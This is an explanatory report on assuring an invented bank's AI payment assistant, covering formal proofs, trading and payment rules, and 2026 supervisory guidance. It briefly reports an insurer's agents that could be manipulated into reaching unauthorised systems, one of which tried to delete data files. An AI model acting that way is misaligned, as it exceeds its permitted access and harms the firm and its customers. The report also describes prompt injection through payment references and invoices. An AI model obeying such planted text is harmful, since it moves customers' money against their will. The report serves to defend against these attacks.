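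AI has since made formal proofs less expensive to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the verification company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software with huge numbers of generated inputs (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

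According to РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, Claude turned those existing tests into mathematical specifications. It then proved that 239 entry points into the libraries would not crash under the stated conditions, and the proof assistant Rocq checked the result. One bug it found along the way took an input of about 64 megabytes and more than two gigabytes of memory to trigger, which helps explain why years of testing had missed it.

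These proofs would not be enough for a payment service. A program that never crashes can still pay the wrong account, so the bank would also need to prove that the program follows the bank's own rule. The proofs also cover only programs that do one thing at a time, on one type of processor and in a simplified model of the Linux operating system. The flaw that lets one approval trigger two payments appears only when a program handles several requests at once, as a payment service does.

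### How aviation accepts proof

Aviation offers regulators a precedent for accepting a proof in place of tests. Authorities in the United States and Europe recognise DO-178C, a standard for aircraft software that lists objectives developers must meet, such as showing that the code satisfies its requirements. DO-333, a supplement from 2011, lets developers meet some of these objectives with formal proofs. By then, Airbus had already replaced some tests of individual program units with proofs for software on the A380.

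DO-333's conditions resemble the five premises. The developer must show that the method never declares a property true when it is false, and must state and justify every assumption. If the proof is about source code, the developer must also show that the property survives compilation. Testing normally reveals which parts of a program the tests never ran, so a developer who replaces tests with proof must find another way to detect missing requirements and code that serves no purpose. DO-333 still requires tests of the finished software on the actual hardware.

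Financial supervisors could accept proofs on similar terms, for example in place of thousands of test cases for releasing payments. They would have to adapt aviation's rules, because aircraft software changes rarely, while a bank may update its systems every week. The bank would therefore need to repeat the proof automatically. Aviation's rules also deal mainly with accidents, but a thief will look for whatever the proof leaves out, so a supervisor should examine the proof's assumptions at least as closely as the proof itself.

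### Questions for proofs and questions for tests

A proof is the right tool when the question covers every possible input and engineers can describe the software exactly. Nobody can describe a language model or a customer that exactly, so questions about their behaviour need tests. Several of the bank's most important questions involve both the software and the behaviour of a model or customer.

| Question | What can answer it | Why |
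|---|---|---|
| Can any sequence of requests from the agent release an unapproved payment, if the software works as described? | Only a proof | There are too many sequences to try |
| Can requests that arrive together use one approval twice? | Only a proof | Tests reach only a few of the possible timings |
| How often does the model draft a payment that the customer did not request? | Only tests | No theory predicts what a model will write |
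| Do customers notice a wrong account number? | Only tests | The answer depends on people |
| Does the assistant complete enough ordinary tasks to be useful? | Only tests | A system that refuses everything satisfies the matching rule |
| Does the live payment service obey the matching rule? | Both | The proof covers all requests, and tests show whether the live system matches the description |
| Does the formal statement capture what the bank promises? | Both, with human judgement | Trial logs expose mistakes in the statement, and proofs show what follows from it |
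| How many wrongful payments should the bank expect in a year? | Both | The proof leaves approval as the only route, and tests measure how often false drafts appear and customers approve them |

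## Older rules for automated trading and payment systems

Financial regulators dealt with software that acts on its own long before banks had AI agents. Trading programs can place more than a thousand orders a second, and payment software can move millions with one message. The table covers five sets of rules for such systems.

| Rule | What the firm must build | What it must test | Who vouches for it, and how often |
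|---|---|---|---|
| US Market Access Rule, for brokers | Limits that reject bad orders before they reach an exchange | Whether the limits and procedures work overall | The chief executive, every year |
| EU Regulation 2017/589, for firms that trade by algorithm | Limits on each order, live monitoring and a way to cancel all open orders | New and changed algorithms before use, and capacity and security every year | The risk function, internal audit and senior management, every year |
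| Article 3 of EU Regulation 2018/389, for payment firms | Customer authentication, including dynamic linking | All the security measures in the regulation, periodically | Independent auditors from inside or outside the firm, at intervals that follow its ordinary audit rules |
| DORA, for EU financial firms | Systems that withstand attacks and failures | Important systems every year, and at selected firms a simulated attack at least every three years | Independent testers, and for the simulated attack also the authorities |
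| Swift's security programme, for banks on its network | Protection for the computers that send payment messages | Compliance with Swift's mandatory controls | The bank, backed by an independent assessor, every year |

### Limits under the broker's own control

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises US securities markets, adopted the Market Access Rule in November 2010. Some brokers had let customers such as hedge funds send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's identity, with no check in between. According to the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), some of these brokers may have relied on customers' assurances that they had their own controls. The SEC gave the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody noticed for two minutes, it would send 120,000 orders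 worth $720 million.

The rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011), requires brokers to reject orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, have an abnormal price or size, or look like duplicates. The broker must keep these checks under its "direct and exclusive control". It may delegate some regulatory checks to a customer that is also a registered broker, but it remains responsible for them. By the same standard, the invented bank would keep its payment limits in its own payment service, where the model's supplier cannot change them.

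The broker must review its controls at least once a year. The chief executive then certifies that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place. This certification is based on periodic testing, according to *Market Access Rule*, a guidance page from FINRA, the US brokers' self-regulatory body. The rule does not require an outside auditor.

In June 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish the Order Protection Rule, which is meant to stop trades at a worse price than another exchange displays. Comments are due by 17 August (Sidley, *SEC Proposes Rescission of the Order Protection Rule*, 2026). The proposal includes matching amendments to the Market Access Rule (Morrison Foerster, *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation*, 2026). However, the Market Access Rule refers to the Order Protection Rule only in an exemption for brokers that route orders for exchanges. Its limits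 and annual certificate do not depend on the Order Protection Rule.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. Its chief executive signed the certificate in March 2012, and less than five months later a software fault cost the firm more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs what happened:

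1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg, which split a customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. The code stayed on the servers.
2. In 2005 engineers moved the counter that told Power Peg when the customer's order was complete. They did not retest Power Peg.
3. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on the eight servers of its order router. The new code reused a flag that had once activated Power Peg. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work.
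4. On 1 August, from 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.
5. Once trading began, the eighth server ran Power Peg without a working counter. While processing 212 customer orders, it sent millions of orders and made more than 4 million trades.
6. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the other seven servers, which activated Power Peg there too.

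Knight stopped the orders after about 45 minutes. By then it had unwanted holdings of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion of 74 others that it did not own. The loss averaged roughly $10 million a minute.

Knight had checks where orders entered its systems but none where they left the router, where comparing outgoing orders with incoming ones would have exposed the fault. The payment assistant's matching rule makes this kind of comparison and never lets more money out than customers have approved. Knight had also set a $2 million limit on the account where the unexplained trades accumulated, but no software enforced it. Staff were supposed to notice large positions on a monitoring screen that did not display the limits, raised no alerts and lagged when trading was heavy.

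The SEC also criticised the reviews behind the certificate. Compliance staff had listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011 leftover test data had caused a loss of nearly $7.5 million, and Knight had responded with fixes for that particular problem. The certificate stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, a drafting error that the chief executive did not notice.

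An auditor of the payment assistant could make the same mistake as Knight's compliance staff. Testing the controls on the bank's list, even if they all work, will not reveal a refund route that has no control. The auditor has to start by listing the routes to the ledger, then check which control, if any, covers each one.

Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013). It neither admitted nor denied the findings, and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls and software development.

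### The EU's rules for trading algorithms

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) is more detailed than the US rule. Besides limits on price, value and size, it requires a throttle, which switches off an algorithm that has repeated its strategy a preset number of times and keeps it off until a designated employee turns it back on. A throttle on Knight's router would probably have ended the episode early.

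Firms also need a "kill functionality", which lets them cancel all their unexecuted orders immediately. To use it, they must know which algorithm, and which trader or client, is responsible for each order. The invented bank could build a similar switch that revokes the payment assistant's credential and freezes its waiting drafts. The switch would not recover money already sent, so the bank would have to rely mainly on checks before payment.

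Before using a new or substantially changed trading algorithm, a firm must test it away from its live systems and then set limits on the value and number of its orders. Every year the firm simulates cyberattacks and checks that its systems can handle twice the highest volume of the previous six months. The risk function writes a validation report, which internal audit examines and senior management approves. The firm must also record who made each material change to the software, who approved it and when.

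The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, published non-binding guidance on these rules in February 2026. Its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) says firms should consider new tests after changes such as retraining a machine-learning component. It also warns that many small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. The rules still apply when a trader authorises each order, because an algorithm chose the order's details. A bank could apply the same reasoning to an assistant that drafts payments for a customer to approve.

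ESMA also expects "hard blocks", limits that a trader cannot override alone or with someone else's consent. Changing one requires a thorough review involving the risk and compliance functions. Traders must not be able to get around a block by splitting a large order into small ones, and firms should check the running total as well as each small order, partly to catch loops like Knight's. The invented bank also needs to check a running total, because if its only limit were £1,000 per payment, an agent could send £10,000 in ten drafts.

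### Audits of payment authentication

In the EU, banks already have to audit the step in which a customer approves a payment. Article 3 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires the auditors to know both IT security and payments and to be operationally independent. Supervisors can ask for the full report. Banks that skip strong authentication on payments their own analysis rates as low-risk must have that analysis and their reported fraud rates audited every year, with an external auditor doing so in the first year and at least every three years after that.

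The European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates bank supervision in the EU, has answered questions from accounting firms about Article 3. One answer, *Review of Security Measures*, confirms that the general audit does not need an external auditor. Another firm asked whether auditors should test both design effectiveness (whether a control would work if run as designed) and operating effectiveness (whether it did work over a period). The reply, *Review of the security measures*, explains that the regulation sets no format for the audit or the report, but does not answer the question about effectiveness. Anyone relying on an Article 3 report therefore needs to find out which of the two the auditor tested.

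The audit of the payment assistant should show whether dynamic linking works. It need not show whether money can leave without any customer approval, for example through the refund system, because the regulation covers authentication and secure communication but not every way to post a transaction to the ledger.

Article 3 may change when the EU's new Payment Services Regulation takes effect. The EBA must write new technical standards, most of them due 12 to 18 months after the regulation enters into force, according to PwC Legal's *EU's New Payments Framework* (2026).

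### Attacks on live systems

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, covers all of a financial firm's technology. At least once a year, most firms must test all systems that support critical or important functions, using testers who are independent of the people who run those systems. The *Commission Delegated Regulation that supports DORA regulation* requires smaller firms under a simplified regime to have a security testing plan based on the threats each firm has identified.

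Supervisors also select firms that must undergo threat-led penetration testing, normally at least every three years. Specialists study who is likely to attack the firm and how, then imitate those attackers on its live systems. Under technical standards from 2025, the attack phase lasts at least 12 weeks, and only a few people at the firm know about it. The largest banks must always use external testers, and firms that use their own staff must bring in external testers for every third test. Afterwards, the authorities confirm in writing that the test met the requirements.

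This is the only one of the five rules that requires testers to attack the live system as a thief would. Within agreed limits, testers could send the invented bank's customers one-cent payments with hostile notes and check whether any money moves. But the test covers only the functions the bank selects and the authorities approve. If the bank classifies its read-only assistant as a minor support tool, testers may never test it, even though its tickets reach the refund system.

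The theft from Bangladesh's central bank in February 2016 shows why the sending bank's own computers matter. Banks around the world send each other payment instructions through Swift, a cooperative they own. Thieves broke into Bangladesh Bank's network, obtained its Swift credentials and sent 35 instructions to transfer about $951 million from its dollar account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Most of the instructions failed, but $81 million reached accounts in the Philippines. Another $20 million went to Sri Lanka but came back after a bank there became suspicious of a misspelt name. The thieves had also installed software that hid the transfers from Bangladesh Bank's staff.

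Swift's network had worked correctly, since the messages came from the right bank with valid credentials. An agent that holds a payment credential creates the same problem, because the systems behind it can't tell from a valid credential whether the transfer was authorized.

Swift announced its Customer Security Programme later in 2016. Banks must separate the computers that send Swift messages from the rest of their network, restrict who can use them and look for unusual activity. Each bank declares every year whether it complies. At first many banks assessed themselves, but since 2021 an independent assessor has had to support the declaration. The assessor can be an outside firm or the bank's own risk, compliance or audit staff, if they are independent of the team that runs the system. Swift revises the controls every year and can report banks that fall short to their supervisors. Banks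 can also ask to see each other's declarations.

### What carries over to agents

The two trading rules put hard limits outside the software that decides what to buy or sell, and dynamic linking puts a similar limit on payments. These limits don't depend on how the software makes decisions, so the trading limits would still block the same orders if a language model replaced the trading algorithm.

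The rules differ more on independent review. The US rule requires only a certificate from the chief executive, who has an interest in the result, and Knight's certificate provided little assurance. Article 3 and Swift allow internal reviewers who did not run the system. Only DORA's simulated attacks and the audits of low-risk exemptions require external reviewers, and firms other than the largest banks may use their own staff for two of every three attacks or audits.

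Somebody must also be able to stop the system. The SEC found that Knight's engineers had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. ESMA expects a firm that uses an outside supplier's algorithm to be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent. A bank that rents its model from a supplier should likewise be able to suspend its assistant without the supplier's consent, and should practise doing so.

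### Where the comparison fails

Most trading algorithms read prices, quantities and other data in fixed formats, not instructions in ordinary language from the public. Someone can mislead such an algorithm with false orders, but cannot write to it and ask it to buy. The payment assistant reads whatever a stranger puts in a payment reference. Testing it at twice its usual message volume would show whether it can handle the load, but not how it responds to a hostile message.

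Some trading programs read the news, so the difference is not absolute. In April 2013 hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House, and US share prices fell by about 1% within minutes before recovering. Many traders blamed automated selling. ESMA notes that firms now use generative AI to produce trading signals, often with no person involved before the order goes out. It expects firms to consider the risks of such signals when they design their limits. Trading firms may therefore come to share some of the banks' problem.

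Limits on price and size are also better at catching faults than theft. Knight's orders were abnormal in number and total value, so a simple limit could have caught them. But a fraudulent £40 payment to a new account looks like a legitimate payment to a plumber. The bank can detect the fraud only by checking whether the customer approved that account, so the payment assistant needs the matching rule as well as limits.

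Trading firms can also choose who sends them orders. Before an EU firm lets a client trade through its systems, it must examine the client's ownership, finances, controls and, where available, disciplinary history. It must then pass all the client's orders through controls that it sets. A bank can pass all its assistant's payment orders through such controls, but it cannot vet everyone who might send a customer one cent.

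## What financial supervisors now ask about AI agents

The rules for trading and payments cover AI agents without mentioning them. During 2026 several supervisors addressed agents directly, mostly in non-binding guidance. An auditor of the hypothetical bank would want to know whether each document calls for proof, testing, or neither.

### A gap in the American guidance

From 2011, US banks followed guidance on checking their models by examining each model's design, monitoring it in use and comparing its predictions with what later happened. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, or OCC (2026), which supervises national banks, announced a replacement on 17 April 2026 in coordination with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The OCC withdrew the 2011 guidance, a handbook on model risk and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring. The new guidance is OCC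 Bulletin 2026-13, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2.

The agencies' guidance on model risk does not apply to generative or agentic AI. American Banker's opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* quotes their reason, that such models are "novel and rapidly evolving". If the invented bank were American, the guidance would cover the statistical model that scores its payments for fraud, but not the language model that drafts them.

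The exclusion is easy to defend, because the old methods depend on understanding how a model reaches its results. Applying them to a language model might have created a lot of paperwork without providing much assurance. But according to the law firm Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the agencies offered no replacement beyond noting that a bank's existing risk management and governance should inform its controls for these technologies.

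### The OCC's guide for examiners

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with Bulletin 2026-54, a framework for its examiners. The law firm Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) explains that the bulletin follows an executive order in using "super intelligence" for what US law previously called artificial intelligence. The term includes ordinary customer-service chatbots and does not imply superhuman ability.

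The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. The law firm Mayer Brown points out in *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) that the framework's wording is mostly permissive, with many sentences about what a bank "may" document or "could" consider.

The OCC's framework has 16 components grouped into six pillars. The first two columns below follow the definitions in National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"*, and the third applies them to the invented bank.

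| Pillar | What examiners consider | Example for the payment assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Which actions the bank has authorised | It may create drafts but not release them |
| Risk | What happens if an output or action is wrong | A customer loses money and may not get it back |
| Control | Safeguards against unauthorised or unsafe actions | The payment service refuses any draft without approval |
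| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable | A named manager reviews the refused requests |
| Resilience | Whether the bank can detect, contain and repair failures | Staff can revoke the assistant's credential and repay customers |
| Assurance | Whether the controls keep working | Testers rerun the hostile stand-in after every change |

### Four levels of risk

The OCC ties the strength of a bank's controls to the harm an agent could do, not to how advanced its technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based program that can initiate transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write internal drafts. Steptoe lists seven factors for judging a use: the consequences of its decisions, whether they can be reversed, the impact on customers or finances, autonomy, the sensitivity of the data, explainability, and where the model or service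 comes from.

The framework illustrates the result with four tiers, which the law firm Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026) reproduces in full.

| Tier | Typical features | Some of the OCC's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1, critical | Acts directly and at least partly autonomously, is hard to reverse, and has a high impact | Autonomous payment agent, release of payments held for suspected fraud |
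| 2, high | Acts directly or weighs heavily in decisions, while a person monitors it | Messages to customers that an agent initiates, changes to internal code or data access |
| 3, moderate | Supports decisions that a person must approve, with reversible results and limited sensitive data | Research assistance, summaries for credit memos |
| 4, low | Takes no direct action and has no access to customer or financial data | General questions from employees |

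The payment assistant does not fit neatly into any of these tiers. A person has to approve every payment, as in tier 3, but the assistant reads sensitive data and a completed payment is hard to reverse. The bank should probably treat it as tier 1, because if the approval step fails, the assistant can make payments autonomously.

The read-only assistant is easier to misjudge. As long as its tickets reached the old queue, it could trigger refunds of up to £50 that nobody approved, so for that purpose it acted directly. A reviewer relying on its product description might still put it in tier 2 or 3. Steptoe notes that a change in an agent's authority or access can alter its risk even if the model stays the same. Here the bank had changed only who could open tickets. The bank therefore needs its graph of permissions before it can assign a tier.

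The tier 2 example of code changes is relevant for the same reason. An agent that helps engineers edit access rules may never handle a payment, but it could give another agent permission to make one.

### Boundaries that someone can test

The framework suggests that a bank write down what each system is and is not designed to do, who may use it, which data and systems it may access, and when a person must review or suspend it. According to Mayer Brown, the OCC adds that the bank may state these boundaries in testable terms instead of describing the system's capabilities in general.

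"The assistant helps customers with everyday questions and does not handle payments" is a general description. An examiner would have trouble designing a test for it, because a refund might or might not count as handling a payment. A testable version for the read-only assistant could have three parts:

- Its credential permits the four listed tools and nothing else.
- No command on the bank's list of transfer commands ever carries its credential.
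- No program that can request a refund reads its tickets.

Testers can check the first and third with the hostile stand-in, and the second also from the logs. They can also test the stronger claim that no message affects any transfer, but only with paired runs.

Mayer Brown recommends putting such limits into the contract when a supplier runs the agent. In its example, a customer-service agent may answer account questions and schedule appointments, but may not waive fees, issue refunds or accept liability for a claim. The firm also suggests that the supplier report every action outside those limits, even if only material ones entitle the bank to compensation.

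The OCC's most useful point for an auditor is that a bank may treat activity outside the approved purpose as a control failure "even when the resulting output or action appears reasonable". Suppose one of the read-only assistant's tickets leads the old workflow to refund £20 that the bank owed. The ledger is correct and the customer has no complaint, so ordinary error checks find nothing. Under the OCC's approach, the bank can still treat the refund as a control failure and discover that the assistant's tickets can trigger payments, before a thief exploits this.

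To find such cases, Crowell & Moring suggest considering whether the bank can compare a system's logged actions with its permissions. This works well for requests the agent sends directly. But the payment log records the £20 refund under the refund system's credential, so the comparison will miss it unless the bank attaches an identifier to each ticket and carries that identifier through every later step.

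### Testing by name, but not proof

The assurance pillar covers evidence that controls remain effective. National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* lists adversarial testing, subjective testing, red-team testing (in which people play the attacker) and testing graded by a language model. It also lists independent challenge, audit, documentation and supplier risk management. Mathematical proof is not on the list, but the OCC presents its considerations as illustrative, so a bank could offer a proof about its payment service alongside its test results.

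Some methods on the OCC's list are more useful than others for checking whether customer messages can trigger transfers. A language model can grade thousands of conversations for tone or accuracy, but the ledger is better evidence of whether money moved. The list does not rank the methods, so a bank could grade many conversations, never run a test attack on its payment service, and still report that it had done testing.

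Steptoe reports that, under the framework, validating a system once may not be enough if its outputs vary or its behaviour changes with new prompts or a supplier's update. Some consequential or fast-changing uses may also warrant more frequent audits.

The OCC is also sceptical of approval without substance, which it calls "a nominal click" in a phrase quoted by Crowell & Moring. It distinguishes a person who approves an action before it happens from one who monitors the system and can step in. Both need the expertise, information, time and authority to stop the action. The National Law Review notes that a large volume of approvals can undermine this arrangement. A clerk who has 48 seconds to review each draft is an example.

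The OCC is also concerned about systems that stay online while doing the wrong thing. Monitoring that checks only whether an assistant is running would not detect it drafting payments to a thief. The framework therefore points to limits on how fast an agent can act, automatic cut-offs, kill switches and tested procedures for repaying customers. It also keeps the bank accountable when a supplier provides the agent, even if the supplier built it on another company's model.

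### What an examiner can do with a finding

US examiners can issue a formal criticism called a matter requiring attention. The OCC and the FDIC have applied a stricter test for issuing one since 2 November 2026, two days before the framework appeared. According to Crowell & Moring, examiners now need either an actual violation of a banking-related law or an imprudent practice that meets criteria for material financial risk. Neither a departure from the framework nor a possible future violation is enough by itself.

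Suppose OCC examiners find the path from the read-only assistant's tickets to the refund system before anyone has exploited it, so no transfer has broken any law. They can raise the problem with the bank, but to make it a formal matter they would have to show that the financial risk is material. That argument is fairly strong if a million customers could each trigger a £50 refund, which would put £50 million at stake. If the path works for only a few hundred accounts, the design flaw is the same, but the examiners may have to rely on persuasion.

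Existing law still applies once money has moved. Crowell & Moring point out that a bank's access controls and records are relevant to whether a customer authorised a disputed transfer. Good evidence about the assistant therefore helps the bank in a dispute, even if no examiner asks for it.

The OCC supervises only some US banks. State supervisors, who help supervise state-chartered banks, published their own framework in September 2026 through the Conference of State Bank Supervisors. Steptoe describes it as a risk-based approach for state examiners and does not mention proof or testing. New York's financial regulator was more specific in a May advisory. According to Crowell & Moring, it noted that secure programming may include extra testing, validation and human oversight of AI-written code before a firm uses it.

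In February 2026 the US Treasury backed a voluntary AI risk framework with 230 control objectives for financial firms. It adapts a general framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which includes testing as one way to measure risk. A long list makes a missing control easier to notice, but checking every item on it may not reveal a route that has no control, as at Knight Capital.

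### The Financial Stability Board's draft and final text

The international document that came closest to the transfer question was a draft. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities, and its members are not bound by its recommendations. FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), published for consultation on 10 June, included a short passage on agents that carry out financial transactions, especially with customers' funds. It listed three kinds of control:

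- human approval or dual authorisation for transactions above a certain value
- restrictions on agents' direct access to payment systems, with a person carrying out the transaction
- an audit trail of agents' transactions.

The threshold would do little to stop a thief who takes £40 from each of 100,000 customers, for a total of £4 million. The restriction on access is a much stronger control because it limits payments of any size. But the draft's version relies on a person to carry out the transaction, and a clerk who pays a refund because the assistant's ticket recommends it would meet that requirement. The bank still has to ensure that the person works from evidence the agent did not write.

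The draft also recommended giving each agent least privilege and its own identifier, and having testers try to make agents act outside their limits. It suggested testing agents' interactions both before and after deployment, and assigning the monitoring to staff who did not build the system. It told firms to investigate when reviewers approve everything an agent recommends. The draft said AI could in future be included in simulated attacks on live systems, the kind DORA requires at selected EU firms, but called for more work on the ethical, legal and practical implications.

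The FSB published the final text on 15 October. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists the text's 12 voluntary practices, four on firm-wide governance and eight on managing AI from selection to use. The practices on performance and on cybersecurity mention testing by name, but none of the 12 mentions proof.

The FSB strengthened its advice on agents after the consultation. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that, in the final text, the FSB calls more intensive human oversight critical in higher-risk uses and tells firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. For the payment assistant, any new payee would be a sensible trigger, since a limit based only on the amount would let the £40 thefts through.

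The final text also drops a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees" and now warns that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. This is an improvement, particularly for access control. A bank may give a new clerk the same permissions as the rest of the department, but an agent needs narrower ones because the bank can expect a clerk, but not an agent, to ignore an order hidden in an invoice.

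PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes another warning that agents' actions and capabilities can change when they gain new tools or receive new prompts. DIGIT describes a case from the final report where a large life insurer found during testing that its agents could be manipulated into trying to reach unauthorised systems, and one tried to delete data files. These tests show what an agent will attempt, but its success depends on its permissions.

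None of these three news reports mentions the draft's restriction on access to payment systems or its dual authorisation control. A bank citing either control should attribute it to the June draft unless it has found the same wording in the final report. Both controls are sensible whether or not the FSB kept them.

### Singapore, the EU, Britain and Hong Kong

The Monetary Authority of Singapore issued guidelines on managing AI risk on 7 October 2026, with deadlines for firms in 2027 and 2028. Its November 2025 draft listed evaluation and testing among the controls expected over an AI system's life. The guidelines carry more weight with an examiner than SAFR, the industry proposal for a checkpoint between an agent's decisions and their execution.

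In the EU, the strictest relevant rules are still those that apply with or without AI. DORA requires testing, and the payment rules require dynamic linking. The AI Act adds testing and other duties for uses it classifies as high-risk, which include assessing a person's creditworthiness but not preparing or making payments. A European bank could therefore face heavier AI-specific duties for a model that scores loans than for an agent that drafts transfers.

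British regulators have mostly relied on existing rules. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) said in 2025 that it did not plan to write extra regulations for AI. Mondaq (2026) reports that the FCA has since added a section on frontier AI (the most capable models) to its web page on operational resilience. The Bank of England's principles for model risk, in force since May 2024, call for testing and independent validation of models, including AI models.

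The FSB's draft also describes a British scenario library, maintained by a group of authorities and firms, that firms can use to test their resilience. In one scenario added in 2026, an attacker uses AI agents to bypass a firm's internal controls, create staff accounts and make unauthorised transactions. This tests more than a chatbot's replies, but the attacker supplies the agents. The invented bank would need another scenario, in which a stranger's text makes the bank's own agent act against a customer.

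Hong Kong's banking supervisor told banks in its 2019 principles on AI to validate models rigorously before using them. In August 2024 it added that banks should keep a person in control of decisions during the early stages of customer-facing generative AI. The invented bank could meet that expectation by having the customer approve each draft, though it would be unwise to remove this step after the early stage.

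| Document | What it calls for by name | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US model risk guidance, April 2026 | Neither, for agents, because it excludes them | Non-binding guidance |
| OCC framework, November 2026 | Testing, including simulated attacks | Resource for examiners |
| FSB practices, October 2026 | Testing | Voluntary |
| Singapore's AI guidelines | Testing, in the 2025 draft | Supervisory guidelines |
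| EU's DORA | Testing, including attacks on live systems at selected firms | Law |
| Britain's model risk principles | Testing and independent validation | Supervisory expectations |
| Hong Kong's AI principles | Validation before use | Supervisory principles |

### Flexible principles or a standard to meet

Banks' trade associations largely support this approach. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026) urged the FSB to keep its practices principles-based, proportionate and technology-neutral, and not to let examples and case studies become prescriptive rules. The American Bankers Association and the Institute of International Finance also generally supported the FSB's non-prescriptive approach, according to GRIP's *Industry bodies broadly approve of FSB responsible AI adoption proposals*.

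Supervisors have good reasons to be flexible. A small bank whose agent searches help pages does not need the same controls as a large bank whose agent drafts payments. Detailed testing rules would also become outdated quickly, because developers would soon train their models on any fixed list of hostile messages.

Critics complain that banks have no definite standard to meet. The American Banker article argues that the April guidance leaves bankers to resolve many concerns about agents on their own. The OCC's framework addresses some of these concerns, but it lists only things a bank "may" do, so a bank cannot tell from it when it has done enough. Two examiners could reach different conclusions about the same payment assistant, both consistent with the framework.

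It also makes a bank's own statements hard to check. In its *Response to Consultation*, EthicAI told the FSB that what an independent assessor finds can differ from what an organisation attests to. EthicAI sells such assessments, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but Knight Capital's certificate is a well-documented example of the problem.

The argument for flexibility is much stronger for methods than for outcomes. Nobody knows which attacks will work on next year's models, so supervisors should be slow to prescribe particular tests. But the rule that a payment must match what the customer approved does not depend on the model. The EU required dynamic linking before banks had agents of this kind, and the requirement applies unchanged to the payment assistant.

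A supervisor could therefore specify the outcome and let each bank choose the method. It could require that no agent be able to release a payment without a matching authorisation, and that the bank show this for every route to the ledger. One bank might use a proof, while another might remove the agent's access altogether. The exceptions for refunds and standing orders would be difficult to write. Without them, the rule would forbid ordinary banking, but if they were too loose, a thief could exploit them.

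## The evidence an auditor would need

A supervisor who sets the outcome and lets the bank choose the method still needs someone to check the result. Auditors have tested automated controls in accounting software for decades. Their methods work well for the invented bank's payment service but poorly for a language model, so the auditor has to establish early which of the two the bank relies on.

### How auditors test software

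*AS 2201* (2007), the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's standard for auditing US-listed companies' controls over financial reporting, has auditors test both the design effectiveness and the operating effectiveness of a control. The same reasoning applies to other controls. If the payment service compares only the payee's name with the approval, its design is deficient, because a thief can use the approved payee's name. If it compares account numbers but an engineer switched the comparison off for a weekend in May, the control has a sound design but did not operate effectively.

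The standard ranks four ways of testing a control from weakest to strongest: asking staff, watching them work, inspecting documents, and performing the control again. Asking is never enough by itself, so an engineer's word that the read-only assistant cannot issue refunds is weak evidence. An auditor would get much stronger evidence by sending a refund request with the assistant's own credential and checking whether it is refused.

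The PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 2*, which AS 2201 replaced, gives worked examples of how many tests an auditor needs. In one, a company's software pays an invoice only if it matches an approved order and a record that the goods arrived. The auditor tries to approve an invoice without these, enter an invoice twice, pay a supplier not on the company's list, and edit that list. The software blocks every attempt, and one of each kind is enough. When a clerk does the matching by hand, the auditor checks 25 payments and repeats the clerk's comparison for them, because a signature does not prove that the clerk read anything.

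One test of a software control is enough because software applies the same rule every time. The Journal of Accountancy explained in 2001 that this consistency may let auditors test less, but they should then consider checking that the control keeps working. To check this, they rely on IT general controls, which govern who can use a system, who can change it and how staff run it.

AUASB's *ASA 315 and the Auditor's Responsibilities for General IT Controls* (2022), a staff bulletin from Australia's audit standard-setter, shows how a gap in these controls can undermine a good test. In its example, a company has a sound matching control and a sound procedure for changing it, but doesn't protect the database that stores the passwords of the people allowed to make changes. Anyone who gets into the database can log in as one of them and alter the control, so the auditor may be unable to rely on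 the test. The auditor may still be able to rely on it if the change logs show that nobody altered anything.

If the general controls work, the auditor can use baselining, which AS 2201 calls benchmarking. The auditor tests a fully automated control once, and in later years confirms that the program has not changed instead of repeating the test. The auditor also has to consider the data the program uses. An unchanged program that calculates interest may still give wrong results if someone has altered its table of rates.

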